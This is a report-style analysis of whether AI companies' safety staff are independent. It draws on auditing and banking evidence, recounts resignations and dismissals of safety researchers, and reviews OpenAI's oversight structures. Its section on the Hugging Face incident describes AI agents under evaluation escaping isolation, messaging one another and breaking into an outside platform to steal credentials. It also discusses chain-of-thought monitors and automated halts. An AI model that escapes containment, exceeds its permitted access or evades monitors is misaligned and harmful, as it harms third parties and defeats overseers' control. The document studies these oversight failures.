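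Because the researchers chose factories for the new rules at random, they could attribute these changes to the rules. They could not determine how much each part contributed, because every factory in the new system got all the parts together. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If the factory still chose its auditor, repeat checks would have less effect because a reputation for leniency would still attract business. Better pay without checks would leave room for bribes, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking the readings. An AI company that gave its testers a new reporting line but no extra time or computing power would copy only one part of this reform.

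### Chief risk officers at banks

Banks are closer to AI companies in that their risk staff are employees who have to restrain profitable colleagues. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at 72 large American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. In an earlier draft (2010), they measured a risk officer's power partly by whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's.

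Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008, better returns and lower tail risk, measured by how far a bank's shares fell on its worst days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next, even in comparisons of the same bank over time.

These are correlations. A bank that becomes more cautious may both cut its risks and promote its risk officer, without one causing the other. Ellul and Yerramilli tested for this statistically and concluded that changes in caution could not explain the whole pattern, but they admit the two explanations are very hard to separate. They also found that banks with high tail risk in the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade, so the bad experience did not lead them to catch up.

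The reporting line may matter too. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) summarizes a 2012 study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid. The study found that bank shares performed better in 2007 and 2008 if the chief risk officer reported to the board, and that having a risk committee made no difference. This too is a correlation, and share performance is an indirect measure of whether a risk officer's warnings changed anything.

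Balasubramanyan and colleagues' own results are less encouraging. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. Using data on 94 banks, the researchers compared banks that had to make changes with those that already complied, and banks just above the size limits with those just below. Risk fell across the industry after the law passed, but neither the committees nor the risk officers appeared to have caused the fall. There was weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased risk.

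This design is better than Ellul and Yerramilli's for finding causes, but it addresses a narrower question. The researchers counted any executive with "risk" in their title as a chief risk officer, and they could not tell from public filings whether that executive reported directly to the chief executive and the risk committee. So their results cast doubt on the value of creating the post but don't show whether giving its holder power would help. Most of the banks that the law forced to act had until 2015 to comply, and some may have done only what it required.

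Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, likewise found that setting up a risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that the committees are valuable anyway, and many large banks had one before the law required it. A bank makes money by taking risks, so a committee can be useful without lowering them. But if an AI company sets up a safety committee to reduce the danger from its models, the committee has to reduce that danger to serve its purpose.

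### How well the comparison with AI holds

Pollution auditors in Gujarat had a standard method for taking readings and a legal limit to compare them with. When independent engineers got a very different result ten days later, the auditor had probably been wrong or dishonest. Two honest AI testers can disagree about the same model because one asked better questions or gave the model better tools. Gomez and colleagues describe both the standards and the methods for evaluating frontier models as immature. A company that paid its testers for agreeing with a second team might therefore reward them for copying that team's methods and missing the same problems.

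The lack of agreed tests probably makes the bias worse, though. The auditors in the 2010 experiment leaned towards whoever had hired them when the rules were unclear, and the rules are unclear for nearly every judgment about whether a model's help is "substantial". AI companies may therefore need independent testers more than factories do, and have fewer ways to check whether those testers are right.

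The consequences of a bad finding also differ. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity, which presumably explains why more honest audits led to cleaner factories. An American AI company can usually release its model despite an honest and alarming report. AI companies also lack a long record of losses like the one economists used to compare banks, because the worst harms that safety staff try to prevent have not happened. If they do happen, outsiders will suffer most of the damage, so a company's share price may be a poor guide to the danger.

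### The case for keeping safety staff close

Safety staff who work apart from product teams may be freer to report what they know, but they may also know less. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that defenders of auditors who also sold consulting made a similar argument. The people with the strongest ties to a company often understand it best, and an auditor who had helped build a client's accounting system might notice errors that a stranger would miss.

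Suppose a tester who sits with the product team learns of 90% of the serious problems in a model but, because of the pressures described above, reports only 60% of those, so the board hears about 54% of the problems. A tester in a separate department might report 95% of the problems she learns of. But if engineers no longer mention their doubts to her and she learns of only half the problems, the board hears about 48%. These numbers are invented, and slightly different ones would reverse the result. The board would hear about more problems from the separate tester if she learned of more than 57% of them and still reported 95% of those.

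AI testing may depend on this kind of closeness more than accounting does. Gomez and colleagues note that assessing a model directly takes scarce expertise and close integration with the systems used to train it. Schuett notes that insiders also come to understand a company's norms and culture. A tester who joins the engineers' meetings might hear that nobody trusts a certain safeguard months before anyone writes it down. She can also suggest a fix while it is still easy to make.

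Separate safety staff can make their colleagues less careful. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, found that banks took more risk with derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. They attributed this to moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible then feel freer to take chances. Engineers at an AI company could likewise come to treat safety as another department's job.

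Separating safety staff from the people whose work they review also does not guarantee them influence. Arthur Andersen had a Professional Standards Group to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's advice on Enron. At NASA, more independence alone would not have enabled the safety staff to challenge the engineers' analysis, because they lacked the means to do their own.

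These objections are mostly about where safety staff work and what they can see, while the evidence on pressure is mostly about who pays and appraises them. A company can decide these things separately. For example, testers can work alongside the product team while someone outside it decides their pay, promotion and dismissal. However, that person would see less of the testers' daily work and might ask the head of research how they were doing.

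## What do resignations and open dissent show?

If AI companies put their safety staff under heavy pressure, former staff should be able to describe it. A former employee may claim that managers overruled a safety finding, that the company withheld resources from safety work, or that the race to build more powerful AI is wrong. Only the first claim bears directly on independence, because a fully independent tester could still lack resources or resign because she thought the race was wrong.

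### Reasons people gave for leaving

| Person | When | Work | Main reason given | Nearest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Governance research, OpenAI | He no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as AGI approached | The enterprise is unsafe in this company's hands |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Co-head of Superalignment, OpenAI | Products took priority and his team lacked computing power | Resources withheld |
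| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | Head of Safeguards Research, Anthropic | Constant pressure to set aside what matters most | General pressure |
| Alex Turner | July 2026 | Alignment research, Google DeepMind | A Pentagon deal without binding limits | Objection overruled, but not a test result |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Pretraining, Anthropic | Companies are racing to superintelligence | The enterprise is wrong |
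| David Robinson | October 2026 | Transparency work on OpenAI's safety team | Launches come too fast for proper care | General lack of care |

None of these reasons is that managers ignored a particular test result. The closest is Turner's objection that Google's deal with the Pentagon lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*, he got more than 250 employees to support a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative before he resigned. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner replies that these commitments aren't binding. Managers rejected his detailed objection, which concerned the terms of a contract rather than a measurement of what a model could do.

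Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, described something closer to punishment for raising a concern. In Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he says he received an official warning for sharing a security memo with the directors. When OpenAI later dismissed him, he says, it told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again. By his account, the memo had led the directors to press managers about security. This would fit the earlier suggestion that retaliation becomes more likely when an objection is more likely to work, but it is only his side of the story.

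The lack of public claims that findings were overruled is not very reassuring. Former testers can seldom describe an unreleased model without breaking confidentiality, and some have had to consider non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a former employer. Kokotajlo said he gave up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI. And if a tester softens her own draft, there is no overruled finding to report.

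The claim about resources has better support. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Leike and Ilya Sutskever led the team, and both left in May 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Leike complained about the shortage of computing power and said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities. That month, Fortune (2024) also mentioned reports that the company had not delivered the promised computing power. OpenAI closed the team and said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research.

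This complaint is fairly easy to check, unlike one about culture, because a company can look up which teams used its machines. The answer would also depend on exactly what the company promised. A fifth of the machines OpenAI had in 2023 would be much less than a fifth of everything it bought afterwards, so a fast-growing company could keep the first version of the promise while breaking the second.

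Sharma's complaint is harder to assess. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes his farewell post, in which he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, both in himself and at Anthropic. The quoted passage doesn't identify any decision that he thought was wrong. The article connects his exit with Anthropic's commercial growth and its work with the US military, but the outlet drew that connection itself. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month, and Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported resignations at both companies within a week, but the close timing doesn't show that the people who left had the same reasons.

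Robinson's criticism is more concrete. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks necessary, and pointed to its failure to control its AI during testing. He wants AI companies to copy nuclear plants, which use layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI answered that it was tightening the security of its testing systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Robinson's account supports the idea that deadlines weaken safety work, though containment can also fail when testers are under no pressure.

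Coxon's resignation, which he announced on 8 September 2026, drew by far the most attention. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, AP reported. But he is a poor witness to how managers treat safety findings. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he had moved to safety research only a week before he resigned, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

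Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he criticised both companies, so it is hard to see a financial motive. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, his main objection was that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

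### Closed and reorganised teams

OpenAI's safety teams have also changed often. Its AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, left about a year later, according to Gizmodo. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. Achiam had left the company by mid-August.

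Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026 as the company merged its safety and research teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. Chen argued that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics said a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product.

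Chen makes a good argument for putting testers near the engineers, but OpenAI also changed whom the testers report to. How this affects their independence will depend partly on how OpenAI judges Glaese's work. If her pay and standing depend on launching models on time, she has the same conflict of interest as the head of research in the earlier example. The Next Web does not report Heidecke's own reason for leaving, so his exit is not evidence that he objected to the merger.

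The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among senior staff elsewhere. OpenAI denied this and said it had only changed one leader, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* treats the change as part of a pattern that began with Superalignment. Outsiders could judge better if they knew how many people did this work before and after the change, how much computing power those people had, and how many tests they finished.

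### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The date comes from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had argued for keeping a model's chain of thought readable. The chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem, and monitors can use it to catch bad behaviour. Balesni had proposed in writing that companies not pursue designs that would hide this text, and had discussed the proposal with a board member.

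The most detailed account of OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers is the Wall Street Journal report that appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. After a news site published details of how OpenAI's Astra model worked, the company investigated a suspected leak. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate, simultaneous meetings.

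The researchers say the company gave them different reasons. Korbak says it objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit investigating the Hugging Face incident, although he was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation. Balesni says it told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says it accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

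OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information. In its full statement, in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, the company refers to a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described, and denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

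Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks the different explanations and simultaneous meetings suggest a pretext. He advocates louder dissent by staff, but his suspicion is reasonable. OpenAI may instead have discovered something serious that it cannot describe without exposing a secret or an employee's private affairs. The public evidence doesn't settle which is true.

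In either case, the dismissals could discourage other staff, because a tester who doesn't know what her colleagues did wrong has to guess which conversations are safe and may avoid useful ones. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, but thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it would say so whether or not it meant it. Clear written rules would be better evidence that OpenAI agrees.

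### Dissent by people who stayed

Some Anthropic employees agreed with Coxon in public and kept working there. Evan Hubinger leads research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, posted in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) includes their replies.

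Hubinger and Marks wrote this when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which suggests that its senior safety staff can speak openly about extreme risks. But the company's leaders hold similar views. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Anthropic's prospectus devoted 94 of its 335 pages to warnings, including that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Hubinger and Marks were therefore not contradicting management about the danger, and neither demanded that Anthropic cancel a particular model.

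The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* had much wider support. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that they included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The number of signatories later reached 1,386. In September, Amodei and Altman both endorsed the idea of pacing.

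Because leaders like these supported the letter, signing it looks more like agreeing with management than dissenting. Junior staff took little risk by signing a letter that a founder had signed. The signatories also asked the government to act, so nobody had to oppose their own company's next launch. Many of them might have been willing to sign even against their leaders' wishes, but we can't tell from the letter.

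Turner's petition at Google is a better test because it opposed a specific deal that managers wanted. Google tolerated the petition, at least to the extent that Turner could organise it and then resign, but the deal went ahead. Before OpenAI dismissed him, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. If OpenAI's account of his dismissal is true, he was right that he could criticise the company.

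Agreement between staff and leaders is still useful, because a head of research who takes the danger seriously may listen more carefully to a bad test result. But Marks wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A manager who reasons this way can accept everything a tester reports and still launch the model.

### How far departures are evidence of pressure

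Departures are evidence of pressure only if they are more common under pressure than without it. Suppose 15% of a safety team leaves in a normal year and 30% under heavy pressure. The chance that exactly five people leave a team of 20 is then about 10% in a normal year and 18% under pressure. Five departures would therefore be weak evidence of pressure even to someone who knew both rates, and outsiders seldom know either.

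Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by August 2024. At a normal turnover rate of 15% a year, about three would have left in eight months, so if Kokotajlo's figures are right, something unusual probably happened.

His method was informal, however. He had left in April, and the result depends on whom he counted as AGI safety staff, since others worked on the safety of existing products. He said he could not speak for everyone who left, but suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was unprepared for AGI. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate.

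The news outlet Transformer checked ten contributors to a December 2023 announcement of Superalignment grants and found that only three still worked at OpenAI the following May. One of those three, Collin Burns, had left by August. But the count included more than safety staff, since two of the people who had left ran the company's nonprofit work and its social impact work. Transformer also made the comparison after the departures had become news, when it was more likely to find a high departure rate.

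A fair comparison would include departures from other jobs. In 2026 OpenAI also lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and the head of its applications business. Fortune (2026) lists further exits from the company's video, science and business software teams. An unnamed source in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) called the departures an overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. That explanation is convenient for the company, but such wide turnover makes it harder to attribute any one safety leader's exit to a dispute over safety.

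Where people go next is also ambiguous evidence of why they left. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both joined Anthropic in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). A researcher may move to a rival because it takes safety more seriously, because it pays better, or because friends work there. Joining another frontier developer fits Leike's complaint about resources, but it would be hard to reconcile with a belief that nobody should build such systems. Coxon had moved to Anthropic for its reputation on safety, and when he resigned he said he was leaving the industry.

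Public cases are also a small and unusual sample. Wang guessed that the letter's 1,386 signatories made up 8–10% of staff at the frontier developers, which would mean roughly 14,000 to 17,000 employees. If a tenth left in an ordinary year, that would be at least 1,400 people, and newspapers would report on only a few. Those few tend to have strong views and enough money to leave. Public cases can therefore exaggerate discontent, but they can also understate it, because people who depend on their salaries may keep quiet or leave without explanation.

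AI companies could publish how many safety staff they had at the start of each year and how many left or changed teams, along with the same figures for engineers of similar seniority. Someone outside management could interview those who left and report their reasons without naming them. These figures would miss testers who stay but soften their reports, so the interviews should include current staff.

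## Who can stop a model at OpenAI?

Even if OpenAI kept all its safety staff, their findings would matter only if someone with the power to stop a model heard them and acted. The Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sit above the testers. The advisory group makes recommendations, while the leaders and the SSC can each stop a model. The SSC's members are directors of the nonprofit that controls the company.

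### How a finding reaches the committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims to prevent severe harm from AI, by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It covers three kinds of AI ability: helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could cause severe harm in a new way. OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified them.

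The tester's finding about the pathogen concerns the High threshold for biology. A model reaches this threshold if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological threat than the tools of 2021 did. Her choice between "substantial" and "limited" could therefore determine whether the model needs extra safeguards before launch.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees those decisions.

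The tester's finding could therefore be stopped at either of two stages before it reached anyone outside management. The advisory group might decide that the model's help was below the threshold, or the leadership might reject the group's advice. Company leaders are involved at both stages, so a shared wish to launch could affect both decisions. But they know the technology well enough to catch a faulty test and can act within hours, which a committee of outside directors may not be able to do four days before a launch.

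OpenAI last updated this framework in April 2025. It announced a revision in August 2026 but does not appear to have published one by early December.

### The agreement with California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object, in a memorandum that lists what OpenAI promised in return. Delaware's attorney general obtained nearly the same commitments in a separate statement, according to Not For Private Gain. Five of the California clauses are most directly relevant to independence.

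Under clause 8, the company's directors and members of the SSC may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security matters. A director could not vote to launch the tester's model on the grounds that a delay would hurt the share price, but could still argue that a delay would help a less careful rival or that the mission depends on the revenue. The clause covers directors and committee members, but the company's leadership makes the first decision on the advisory group's recommendation.

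Clause 9 keeps the SSC inside the nonprofit and requires a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, including the development and release of models. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. The SSC could refuse to approve the way OpenAI tests an unreleased model if the term is read broadly, but might have a say only in the final release if it is read narrowly.

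Clause 10 requires the SSC's chair to be a director of the nonprofit but not of the company. The chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives the information the board regularly gets and anything extra it receives on safety. These rights protect him if the other directors try to leave him out, but they help less if managers withhold information from the whole board.

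Clause 11, the strongest, lets the SSC require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the framework's thresholds would allow the model to go ahead. If the advisory group decided that three successes in forty trials fell below the High threshold, the SSC could still stop the launch without proving the group wrong. OpenAI must tell the attorney general before making any material change to the SSC's authority, but it does not need his consent. The nonprofit's board could therefore weaken the SSC, although he would have time to respond.

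Clause 14 gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least one "current" nonprofit director besides the SSC's chair serves only on the nonprofit's board. Directors who sit on both boards may have to review on the nonprofit's behalf a decision they already approved for the company.

The agreement binds OpenAI more firmly than the Preparedness Framework, which the company can rewrite on its own. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

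OpenAI published a second safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements. It has some legal force, because under California law a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The newer framework leaves out the advisory group's assigned responsibilities and the rule about halting development at the Critical threshold. OpenAI (2026) said when it published the document that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. If the critics are right, though, OpenAI could drop some of the steps that matter most to its testers without risking that penalty.

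### Two formal delays

Fortune (2025) reported that the SSC had four members. Kolter said in the same article that the committee's work covered the whole range of safety and security issues, not only existential dangers. It could, for example, halt a chatbot whose design was bad for people's mental health.

The best public evidence of how the committee uses its power is his testimony on 12 May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He testified that the committee had met no pushback.

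Kolter's testimony suggests that the SSC's authority to stop a model is more than a formality. But he was describing his own committee's work, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. Executives may have accepted the delays because they respect the SSC, or because the delays were short and caused few problems. A long delay that executives had opposed would be much better evidence of the SSC's power.

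### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the platform's systems. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack, copying private code and stealing internal credentials. Not For Private Gain gives the following sequence of events, based largely on OpenAI's disclosures and press reports.

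| Date in 2026 | Event | Response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages | A team noticed but did not understand the significance |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation | They advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | Staff fixed the problem and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
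| Between 7 and 16 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend | OpenAI did not realise that its models were responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI then traced it to its own models and said so publicly on 21 July |

The responders' advice on 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. There is no public evidence that a manager pressed them to keep the evaluation running, or that anyone overruled a colleague who wanted to stop it. The responders may have been free to say what they thought and misjudged the danger. In that case, protecting their pay and jobs would not have changed the outcome.

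They also lacked information because, as OpenAI has admitted, its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these evaluations. Yet OpenAI had already warned in the 2025 framework that a model able to get around isolation or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk.

The framework's rule on halting development applies to models at the Critical threshold. OpenAI first put a model in that category on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity. The rule therefore did not settle what the responders should do in June, and they had to judge from the agents' behaviour.

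OpenAI said after the attack that the SSC would oversee its investigation, but it isn't public whether anyone had told the committee about the messages in May, the suspicious activity in June or the crash in July. If nobody had, the committee could not have used its authority, and OpenAI needs a rule about which incidents staff must report to it. If someone had, the members apparently let the evaluations continue, and they may need more expert help.

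Members of Congress have also struggled to get a full account. Rep. Greg Casar's office complained that OpenAI had not said whether it had identified every unauthorised action by the models, or whether it would commit to safeguards that guarantee it won't happen again.

### Who ordered the pauses?

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models twice after the incident. In August it held back training and testing that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The second pause came after a model in training gained limited access to the internet on 20 September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI later shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

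OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly who made these decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that "we" are pausing training and holding back models when more time is needed to meet the company's safety standards. The leadership could have decided alone, followed the advisory group's recommendation, or acted because the SSC required it.

If the leadership acted alone, the pauses are evidence that OpenAI's executives will sometimes put safety ahead of speed. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they say stopping training set them back against competitors, and that they had to decide without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. This supports the case for leaving such decisions to managers, who can act quickly and know what a pause involves. But the executives were under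 heavy public scrutiny after July, so the pauses don't show what they would do about a danger that only their testers knew of. If the SSC insisted on a pause, that would be much stronger evidence of independent control.

OpenAI has since automated some decisions to stop a model. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a system that can halt any research task within 35 seconds. The halt can be triggered by a monitor, a second AI model that watches the one in training. OpenAI says a monitor detected the September incident. If the system fails, work on frontier models stops until it is running again. A monitor has no bonus or promotion to lose, but people still have to choose what it looks for and decide when training can resume.

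The rules for people are changing too. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* promised stronger monitoring and security. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI hopes such documents will eventually become safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks.

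By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its own staff, and another before release to customers. The *Columbia* investigators had criticised NASA for making engineers prove that the shuttle was unsafe. OpenAI's reviews could put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, if the reviewers are free to say no. However, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the SSC. Sending every routine review to a board committee would be impractical, but this wording doesn't make clear which ones must go there.

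OpenAI has also applied the Critical category before updating the framework. Not For Private Gain objects that the company improvised its safeguards for Astra instead of setting the standard in advance. OpenAI did describe the safeguards it required when it announced Astra's rating, so it can argue that it specified them as the framework demands. In November it released a second model with a Critical rating, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. In both cases OpenAI wrote the standard and judged whether it had met it. The SSC can overrule that judgment, but outsiders don't know how closely it reviewed either case.

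### Part-time directors and overlapping boards

Not For Private Gain expresses doubt that the SSC has the means to look closely. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit announced its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations, and it still had no chief executive in September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

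California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents. An SSC member who spent two hours on each would need 160 hours, or four full working weeks, before spending any time on new models. Without staff of its own, the committee must rely largely on the company to choose which incidents it sees.

The OpenAI Foundation maintains that the SSC governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. Taylor's answer is also compatible with real oversight, since bank directors can oversee lending without reviewing every loan. The SSC may be able to get more help. Clause 13 of the agreement requires the company to lend the nonprofit the people and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides how much if they disagree. But borrowed employees would still depend on the company for their pay and promotion,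 so the SSC might need to hire some experts directly.

The overlap between the boards is harder to defend. In September 2026, all of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for example, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined in July run large businesses that are OpenAI customers. These ties don't prove that anyone is biased, and directors who serve on both boards may understand the company better. But under clause 15, the company's own board decides whether outside interests compromise a director's independence. Clause 21 requires annual training on directors' separate duties to the two boards, and the company's chief compliance officer helps provide that training.

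OpenAI has since added Paul Christiano, who led its alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and also advises the US testing centre. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC, and will attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Because he is not a director of the company, he appears to be the second nonprofit-only director that clause 14 requires, provided he took his seat by the late October 2026 deadline.

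The word "current" is ambiguous. If it means someone who was already a director when OpenAI signed the agreement, one of those directors would have to leave the company's board, and appointing a new director would not satisfy the clause. Not For Private Gain seems to read the clause less strictly, since it simply urged OpenAI to name a second nonprofit-only director. Bonta's view is not public. On either reading, Christiano gives the SSC a member who has tested frontier models himself and can question the company's evidence without needing it explained.

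Clause 17 requires the company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. OpenAI had not published one by early September 2026. The first was due around late October, and it is unclear whether it has appeared since. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover what the SSC knew before the Hugging Face attack, when it has delayed models, and how many staff and how much money it has. The agreement doesn't specifically require any of this information, so OpenAI could leave it out.

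In May, more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to revisit the agreement, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November, alleging that it created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

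OpenAI answers that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It also points to the technical and independent reports it has published and to its stronger safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he wins, a court could limit how OpenAI develops and tests its models, and neither its executives nor the SSC could waive those limits.

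## Who can stop a model at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI?

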